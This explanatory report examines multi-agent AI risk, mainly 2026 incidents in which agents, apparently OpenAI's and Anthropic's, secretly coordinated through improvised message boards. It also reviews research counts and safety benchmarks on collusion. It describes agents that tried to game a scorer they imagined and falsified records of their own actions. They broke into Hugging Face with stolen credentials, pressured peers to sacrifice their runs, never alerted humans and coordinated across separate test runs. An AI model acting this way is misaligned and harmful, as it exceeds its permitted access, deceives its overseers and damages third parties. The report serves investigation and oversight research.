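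The author had found the report by Hammond and colleagues before writing, but still thought that a private network of consumers' agents with nobody in charge was essentially new. This scenario is more specific than most of the earlier warnings. However, Moltbook had an operator, who could disconnect every agent by resetting the keys. The description better fits agents that meet on Moltbook and then move to a separate tool, where there may be no way to disconnect them all.

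The first step of the argument holds, since Moltbook had direct messages from the start. The author acknowledged that ClaudeConnect might have had very few users, and the existence of a tool does not show that agents use it to collude. The third step is harder to judge. Kahn doubts that the agents had any goals beyond producing plausible posts. In the laboratory, however, most of the models tested in *Colosseum* showed some tendency to collude once they had a secret channel, but their shared task gave them something to gain. On Moltbook, the clearest incentives, such as promoting a digital coin, came from the owners.

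### What large numbers can prove

The fourth step depends on the second, and a short calculation shows how much. Let *p* be the chance that a given agent takes part in private collusion over some period, and let *N* be the number of agents. If the agents are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

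Nobody has measured *p*, so the values below are only for illustration.

| Chance for each agent | 2.8 million registered accounts | 55,932 active accounts | 17,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | almost 100% | 43% | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 94% | 5% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | 24% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

When *p* is one in a million, the outcome goes from nearly certain to very unlikely depending on what counts as an agent. The last column treats all of one person's agents as a single unit, which is reasonable if they share instructions. The number of owners may have grown since Wiz counted them, but it would need to reach about 700,000 for a 50% chance. Collusion takes at least two agents, so we could count pairs instead, which would make *N* far larger, but most pairs never communicate. The chance is also small for all of these populations if *p* is low enough. At one in 100 million,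 it is less than 3% even with 2.8 million independent agents.

The agents were not independent. Many ran on the same few models, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one human may have controlled several accounts and that some "agents" may have been people. Suppose all 2.8 million agents were split equally among five models, and each model had a one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that made every copy collude. The chance of any collusion would then be about five in a million instead of 94%, but if it happened, at least 560,000 agents would take part. The expected number of colluding agents is 2.8 in both cases.

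Real agents fall between these extremes, because copies of one model may have different instructions, memories and tools. They also read one another's posts, so a proposal to collude could spread and raise *p* for many agents at once. The formula leaves this out, so it could underestimate the risk.

The 94% is the chance of at least one case, whereas the forum post was concerned with collusion to a meaningful degree. Two assistants that agree to hide a failed errand from their owners would count as a case but would hardly threaten anyone else. With 2.8 million independent agents and *p* at one in a million, the chance that ten or more take part is less than one in a thousand. A dangerous conspiracy would also need agents that stay in contact, remember their plan and can carry it out. Li found that three-quarters of the accounts classed as autonomous in the first period of the study never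 posted again.

The forum post is right that nobody could rule out private collusion, since nobody knew *p* and hardly anyone could see the private messages. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make collusion probable. The OpenAI agents that set up their own message board later in the year don't settle the question either, because they belonged to one developer and were working on closely related tasks.

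### The case for an open network

The forum post cited one user on X who argued instead that Moltbook was a good thing, because it provided real data on how large groups of agents behave while the agents were still fairly weak, which could help people prepare for stronger ones. The author would have preferred simulations but accepted that the argument had some merit.

Researchers did study the site. Riegler said that anyone who wants to understand how such a network develops has to collect data from the beginning, and Simula published its archive for others to use. Li examined an unplanned shutdown.

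But Moltbook's mixture of owners, motives and attackers makes its data hard to interpret, because researchers often cannot tell whether a pattern comes from the agents or from their owners. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* gives the lack of a comparable human forum as its most important limitation, since people discussing AI news might behave in much the same way. Moltbook also put its users' own passwords and files at risk, which a simulation would have avoided. An open site is also limited as a way to study private networks, because it gives researchers only the public communication. Outsiders learned how many private conversations Moltbook held because its operator had failed to secure them.

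## Agents that set up their own message boards in 2026

Agents were invited to talk to one another on Moltbook, but in three other cases in 2026, agents communicated without permission from the people who ran them. From May, agents that appear to have been OpenAI's wrote to one another on a German-language wiki. In July, OpenAI agents used a message board inside the company's systems to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Also in July, Anthropic agents coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. The Hugging Face case is by far the best documented, because outside investigators could read the agents' private reasoning as well as their messages.

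### The German wiki

DseWiki is 25 years old, and people had edited it only about 20 times in the past decade. The outside researchers who disclosed the agents' activity on 4 September counted about 18,000 posts on this wiki and similar sites, under about 3,700 names the agents had given themselves.

The researchers worked out the agents' task from their posts. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking up facts on the web. It had plenty of time for the first question, then a long break, then as little as a minute or so for each of the others. An agent whose first question concerned smoking in the United States in 1990 could not tell whether the next would change the country or the year. But many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent could prepare during the break by reading their notes.

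The agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it. They first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, and on 24 May they began posting lists of useful links on DseWiki. On 16 June they started to coordinate in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent posted such a method, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. Another agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and saved a copy under a name that would come last.

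The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but strong. Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" prove little, since anyone can choose a name. About 98.5% of the edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The tool ChatGPT uses to read web pages usually fetched a page within minutes of an agent writing it, which is stronger evidence. A customer running OpenAI's models could also have produced that pattern, but the activity would have been expensive for an outsider, and OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked some of the hacking techniques the agents tried.

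The best evidence that OpenAI itself ran the agents is that people at the company began looking at the pages on 21 June, from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. The timing fits the researchers' inference that OpenAI intervened, but they could not see what the company did or tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test.

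OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, does not mention the wiki. It lists the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an external platform as dating from 26 May, two days after the first links appeared on DseWiki. OpenAI may not have counted wiki pages as files, or may not have connected the two cases. However, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues, who independently investigated the attack, that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. If the visitors to the wiki were OpenAI staff, some people at the company had seen agents coordinating without permission almost three weeks before the attack.

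### From a missing file to a message board

The message board inside OpenAI began with a similar problem. On 12 May an agent in training needed a protein database that it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have it, so it left a note on the server that agents installed software from, asking for the file. The next day other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. OpenAI says the agents did not have to break into anything to do this.

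| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the software server | No known response |
| 26 May | Used information from the notes to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to the board, but they let the evaluation continue |
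| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages |
| 7–8 July | Set up new boards | Evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to the attack |

The decision on 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that staff had traced the alert to agents using a message board to move around the network. The staff therefore knew about the board, unlike the leaders who handled the server failure a week later.

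Rebuilding the server did not stop the agents from leaving messages either. Within about a day of the restart, they had found a different way to do it. OpenAI points out that the model behind most of these agents had been trained while the old board existed. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned from using them.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

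### How a group formed around a common problem

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. Of these tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI gave some of its agents enough computing time to keep trying for days, though it had not intended to give them impossible tasks.

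The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents could not pass a task honestly, they searched their surroundings for another way to pass and noticed signs of other agents on the server. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

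OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, were on the board. Anderson suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The behaviour of the agents on the board therefore doesn't show what a typical OpenAI agent would have done.

Agents with different tasks would normally have had little reason to cooperate, but these agents believed they shared an obstacle. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that an automated scorer would read each agent's record and reject a flag obtained by cheating. A single method of fooling this scorer would have helped them all.

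OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the agents spent most of the next few days trying to defeat one. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags they had worked out.

### Coordinators and rules

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It assigned agents to three projects: swapping the programs they had to attack for easier ones, altering the records of their own actions, and interfering with the scoring directly.

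This coordinator was influential but never in full control. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Many agents passed their work on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that began with the coordinator. Other agents started their own projects, and different coordinators later led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents developed rules for sharing tools and files. An agent could claim a job, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to a teammate who had stopped responding. It announced a countdown, received no objection and went ahead, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier plan, which was too little time for anyone to reply.

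On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who wrote them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later group of agents found the board and began signing messages too.

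### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments required an agent to risk its own task. To learn about the scoring, for example, an agent had to finish its run and arrange for information to reach the board after it had stopped. Other agents tried to crash the program they were attacking, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task.

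The main coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little computing budget left. Some recruiters pressed hard. One reminded a reluctant agent of its promise and argued that the information would "save hundreds". In another experiment, a volunteer announced what it was about to try and never reported back. Other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat it.

These agents often described their choices as altruistic, but many believed they had little left to lose. They expected the scorer to disqualify any agent that had already seen its flag by cheating, and called such agents "poisoned". One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group. It agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. By contrast, the agent that had first suggested reporting back on the scorer abandoned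 its experiment minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. They are less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since it also distracted agents and the group never found a general way to fool the scorer. In Anthropic's laboratory search for software vulnerabilities, coordination had likewise brought little gain in efficiency. But a group has a real advantage in experiments that end an agent's run, because other agents remain to use the result.

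### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could show them how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to obtain private data from the company's servers. After another agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the board during this period, and over 90% of them took part, some perhaps only briefly.

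By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that they eventually ran commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The total of about 700 attackers comes from an AI system that sorted the agents' records. It includes agents that only did supporting work, such as searching for exposed credentials. Including them makes sense for a joint attack, but not all 700 broke into a server.

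An AI system also classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of work | 25 |
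| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two main reports describe the purpose of the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. METR and Redwood Research said, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so the agents could trick it. The classification supports METR and Redwood Research, since learning about the scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, while finding solutions or other agents' records was the primary motive for about 30%. But most agents had both motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

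The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment. They included the last of the eleven that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, but they do not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI discovered its role a week later. After an alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, writes that Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. The Next Web reports that the agents had read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert.

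Some of the agents behind the activity on 19 July ran on a different research model. They had found tools and key material that earlier agents had left on the server. Agents can therefore use a shared place to pass abilities to others that never ran at the same time, even on a different model.

### The agent that refused

Agents often wrote in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the task's intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it".

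Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part in the attack. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as malicious and decided to stay away. Other agents on the board may also have stayed out, but that would not show that they refused, since they could have been busy with something else.

A few agents set narrower limits. One had obtained the power to shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. The agent that vetoed this as manipulation of a real person had also found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Its objection was effective, but it applied to a minor part of what the group was doing.

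None of the agents alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent raised a security concern on the message board instead. The Google DeepMind agents that warned their peers about cheating had official channels for this, but that does not fully explain the OpenAI agents' silence, because they did not look for a way to report what they saw.

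The agents tried to hide their actions mainly from machines. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, all of them apparently small tests. The agents tried to deceive a scorer they imagined and to get past automated security checks, but they wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning.

OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false records in the transcripts, unless the monitors use a separate log. An altered record could mislead anyone who investigates later, even if the agent's written reasoning reveals the change.

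### The UK institute's test runs

The case at the UK AI Security Institute involved a model from a different developer, Anthropic. According to Anderson, the institute announced on 4 August that the model, Mythos 5, had attempted a real supply-chain attack during security testing. In such an attack, someone tampers with software that other people will later install. Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

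The institute also found that agents in different test runs had coordinated through public code repositories. Some used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Testers usually treat separate runs as independent trials. If an agent can use accounts or messages from another run, its results may depend on what the other agent did, and starting a new run may not remove that influence.

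Anderson considers this case less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. He does not say how many agents coordinated, so it is unclear whether they did so regularly or only a few times. The case is useful mainly as evidence that the behaviour was not confined to OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

### Proposed causes

The best-supported causes are impossible tasks and long running times, which both OpenAI and the independent investigators identify. They explain why unsolved tasks dominated the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join when it allowed them more reasoning. But these conditions were not enough by themselves. If OpenAI had spread even 20,000 agents evenly across the test, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, far more than the 1,200 that joined.

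OpenAI traces the habit of communicating to how it trains models to work with subagents through an official collaboration tool, and believes the models generalised from this to cooperating with any agents they came across. In a review of past training, it found rare cases of agents using improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and training then reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

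Anderson reports that OpenAI also thinks subagent training taught agents to defer to one another, which would help explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers. Wijk and colleagues did not verify this, and investigating the behaviour's origins in training was outside their remit. One researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which they thought could explain the behaviour. Only 25 of the 100 agents whose motives they classified cited an assignment or a division of work, which suggests that direct orders were only part of the explanation. Agents might still have deferred more loosely, by following what the others were doing.

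The UK case does not settle the matter, because Anderson thinks that Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, so its agents could have picked up the habit from that training. He would find that less worrying than if agents had learned unsanctioned coordination as a general strategy for success. A developer could test this explanation by comparing similar models trained with and without the collaboration exercises.

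OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such probing of forbidden systems increased over part of the research model's training. Only OpenAI has examined this evidence, and the increase could partly reflect the model's growing ability.

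Anderson argues that the group made its members' faults worse, because agents pointed to their peers to justify continuing. He also acknowledges that those agents were already inclined to cheat. To separate these two effects, someone would need to give identical agents the same impossible task with and without the message board, and no one has reported doing this.

Finally, the agents were running without protections that OpenAI uses in its public products. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding those products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into outside systems. That reduction would be valuable but might not be enough in a large network, where many agents can use what one finds. In this attack, hundreds of agents used the first way into Hugging Face's servers after one agent found it.

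### The terms of the independent investigation

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research was under contract to METR for the investigation. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted about $400,000 in free access to its models, which they used to analyse the data. They first planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

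The extra time changed what the investigators found. On the first visit, they received about 80 transcripts and then roughly 200 more. Later checks showed that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a set covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. The investigators discovered only then that agents had altered some of their own records.

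Shortly before the investigation, METR published its view of what a proper inquiry requires, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The access that Wijk and colleagues received met only some of those requirements.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
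| Complete transcripts of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had added. The agreement left out the earlier boards, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders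 in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that a disguised attempt to insert code was malicious. The investigators checked samples by hand and found no evidence that the analysis agents had deliberately lied, but they could not rule it out.

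No one had been following the agents' reasoning during the attack either. Anderson writes that OpenAI had intentionally disabled monitoring systems for these evaluations. OpenAI describes a narrower gap, saying that it had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, in order to measure the models' full abilities, and had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding work. Some security monitoring was running and produced the alerts in June and July. But because no one had followed the agents' reasoning live, investigators had to reconstruct events from transcripts that did not record the time of each action.

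Critics were harder on OpenAI's own report than on the outside investigation. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes it for including almost none of the agents' reasoning and for treating a deep problem as mostly routine. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, which means the agents had not misunderstood an ambiguous request.

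These limits most affect the explanation of why training produced agents that behaved this way, which relies almost entirely on OpenAI's review of its own data. The conclusions about the board's existence, its approximate size and the agents' cooperation are based on a large body of messages and transcripts.

### What changed afterwards

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created and blocked ExploitGym from running. It later removed the software server from this research environment. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It also worked with JFrog, the company that makes the server software, to confirm and fix the flaws the agents had found. In late August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still pausing some model work and delaying the release of its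 next model, Astra.

In the longer term, OpenAI's technical report says, the company plans stronger barriers between agents and the internet, with several independent controls so that one failure does not give agents access. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluations, and wants to cover every case in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the staff who found the message board had let the evaluation continue.

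Two of the measures deal directly with groups of agents. OpenAI plans to train and test models to resist harmful messages that arrive through unverified channels. It is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, and these will cover unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. With such a rule, senior staff could have learned of the board in May or June, if the people who saw it recognised what it was.

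When OpenAI published the plan, several items listed under "Changes made" were still in development, including the escalation rules and a tool for quickly stopping every evaluation of a given type.

The plan also relies heavily on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. The agents of July 2026 did so freely, even while they tried to falsify other records. Anderson warns that if developers train models against a monitor while bad behaviour still earns a high reward, the models may learn to hide that behaviour or collude with the monitor. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, which should reduce this risk. But Anderson thinks the pressure to evade monitors could also arise indirectly, without any developer intending it.

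## How much research, testing and regulation the subject received

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, three companies that build the most advanced models, published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, none of them mainly about multi-agent safety. The review assigned each paper to one of 11 approaches. Thirty-one papers were about better ways of using human feedback in training, 19 were about interpretability, 10 were about robustness and 9 were about safety evaluations.

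### Company research the count missed

This zero understates what the companies had done. Delaney and colleagues included a paper only if a company had published it on its website or employed its first author, and they found preprints by searching for safety terms in the titles. This method missed some relevant research at DeepMind, which has a team for game theory and multi-agent systems. One example is Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among groups of agents. The title of its second version, "Melting Pot 2.0", contains none of the search terms.

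Each paper also had to go under a single heading. Papers on debate, a method in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge, count as research on human feedback. Debate fails if the two systems collude, so a paper on it can be relevant to multi-agent safety without counting towards its total.

Unpublished work is missing too. A company may keep safety research to itself because the results would help a competitor, or because nobody wants to take the time to write it up. Delaney and colleagues thought company leaders were more interested in multi-agent risks than the companies' publications implied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were both on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

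### Papers at the main conferences

A larger count from 2026 covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed 2,328 as AI safety papers and assigned each of these a single subject. The table shows 11 of the 17 subjects. The other six had 71 papers in total.

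| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting hostile inputs) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
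| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| AI control | 9 | 0.4% |

The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS in the 2026 figure. More than 90% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. If multi-agent safety had a constant share of the total, these conferences would have accepted only about four papers on it in the five years to 2023, and about 41 since. The true split could be weighted even more towards recent years, because several newer safety subjects started from almost nothing.

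The conference figures also make the companies' zero less striking. If 1.9% of the companies' 80 papers had been about multi-agent safety, there would have been one or two of them. Treating each paper as an independent draw, the chance of finding none is

(1 − 0.0193)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. The companies may therefore have neglected the subject no more than everyone else did.

The conference count also misses some relevant work. A paper on training agents to cooperate would probably not be counted as safety research if it didn't present this as a safety problem. A paper on an attack that spreads between agents, such as *Agent Smith*, could reasonably be classified under adversarial robustness or red-teaming. The count also excludes reports, preprints and forum posts, where much of the writing on multi-agent risk appeared. The long survey by Hammond and colleagues, Critch's essays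 and Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents were all published outside the conferences.

AI control shows that a subject can be prominent in AI safety but almost absent from conferences. Researchers in this field try to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, for example by having a weaker but trusted model check its code. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, note that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed the approach and that several philanthropic funders have funded it. Yet the conference data include only 9 papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues found none from the three companies.

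With 45 papers, multi-agent safety was a small subject at these conferences, but that count doesn't show that the field singled it out for neglect. It had more papers than scheming and deception, one of the best-known worries in AI safety. Interpretability may have led partly because it suits academic work. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can study it without the largest models and that it is well suited to publication.

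### What specialists wanted studied

A low count is more troubling if specialists think a subject deserves more attention. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The list had 105 areas in 20 categories, and participants rated only the categories they knew about.

They scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. The importance score showed how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The tractability score showed how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. The survey's category for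 multi-agent interactions contained six areas.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and evaluating multi-agent behaviour | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6–7 |
| Safety and emergent abilities in groups | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |
| Transparency, unequal information and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4–5 |
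| Detecting and preventing collusion | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 5–7 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 6 |

All six came in the top 30. The web summary of the *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls multi-agent systems "a critical priority". IAPS also produced the study by Delaney and colleagues, so the survey and the company count are not fully independent.

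The ranking is less reliable than the summary suggests. Only 76 of the 105 areas received enough ratings to be ranked, and the 29 unranked areas include every area in the categories for privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability. Each multi-agent area had at most seven raters. If one of the seven who rated multi-agent evaluation had given it 3 for importance instead of 5, its promise score would have dropped from 18.35 to 17.16 and its rank from 7th to 14th.

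The raters may also have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written representative papers in each area, so the people who judged research on collusion probably included some who do it. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check. But the same bias would apply to other subjects, and it doesn't explain why specialists in multi-agent systems rated their areas higher than specialists in interpretability rated most of theirs. The raters also largely agreed about multi-agent security, which had one of the five lowest spreads of opinion in the survey.

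Setting the ranks beside the conference count gives a rough comparison of priority with effort, although the two studies draw their categories differently.

| Subject | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Ranks of matching areas in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 13th to 60th |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 32nd to 69th |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2nd, 3rd and 5th |
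| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 7th to 18th |
| AI control | 9 | 15th |

Multi-agent safety is one of several subjects that rank high in priority but have few papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with things like cyberattacks or weapons, are another, but other evidence suggests they are much less neglected than they appear from the number of papers. The companies, METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all carry them out, and Delaney and colleagues counted nine company papers on safety evaluations but none on multi-agent safety. The mismatch between priority and effort is therefore more likely to be real for multi-agent safety than for dangerous capabilities.

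The survey asked what another $10 million would achieve, and a field that already has hundreds of papers may gain less from that sum. A young subject can therefore have a high promise score, and be a better place for the next researcher, even if it should remain smaller than interpretability.

The raters were also less enthusiastic about research that helps agents cooperate. In a separate category, "Mechanism design and multi-agent communication" ranked 64th, with an average importance of 2.8, and ways for agents to reward one another's cooperation ranked 56th. Four or five raters scored each area. The low scores match Critch's view in 2020 that teaching agents to work together would do little by itself to prevent a catastrophe. Counting all research on multi-agent systems as safety work would therefore exaggerate how much attention the dangers had received.

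### Safety tests for groups of agents

Multi-agent risks appear to get more attention in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, than in conference papers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* sorts 40 safety benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026 into ten categories by the type of risk they mainly address. Multi-agent risks are the largest category, with nine benchmarks, followed by memory and stored data with seven, and privacy and loss of human control with six each.

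Multi-agent safety made up 1.9% of conference safety papers but more than a fifth of the benchmarks designed specifically for agents. Much of this difference arises because most of the conference papers were about models rather than agents. Of the nine multi-agent benchmarks, one dates from 2024, six from 2025 and two from early 2026, so researchers who tested agents for safety had begun to take groups seriously before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

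Several of the nine deal directly with private communication. AgentLeak follows sensitive information through 1,000 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance, and checks both the messages agents send one another and their final output. Checking only the final output would have missed 41.7% of the privacy violations. In MAGPIE, agents work together on tasks that require them to share some information and withhold the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information even when told not to, with no attacker involved.

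MultiAgentFraudBench, another benchmark, places scam agents on a simulated social platform, where fraud succeeded about twice as often when the agents colluded. SafeAgents runs existing safety tests on different arrangements of agents. On one test involving dangerous code, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a group with a central coordinator.

ColludeBench, which tests ways to detect agents that hide messages to one another in ordinary text while they set prices, bid in auctions or review papers, has a more encouraging result. Across 600 runs, the combined detection methods caught every case of collusion without a false alarm. But the runs included only prescribed kinds of collusion, and agents that invented their own method might be harder to catch.

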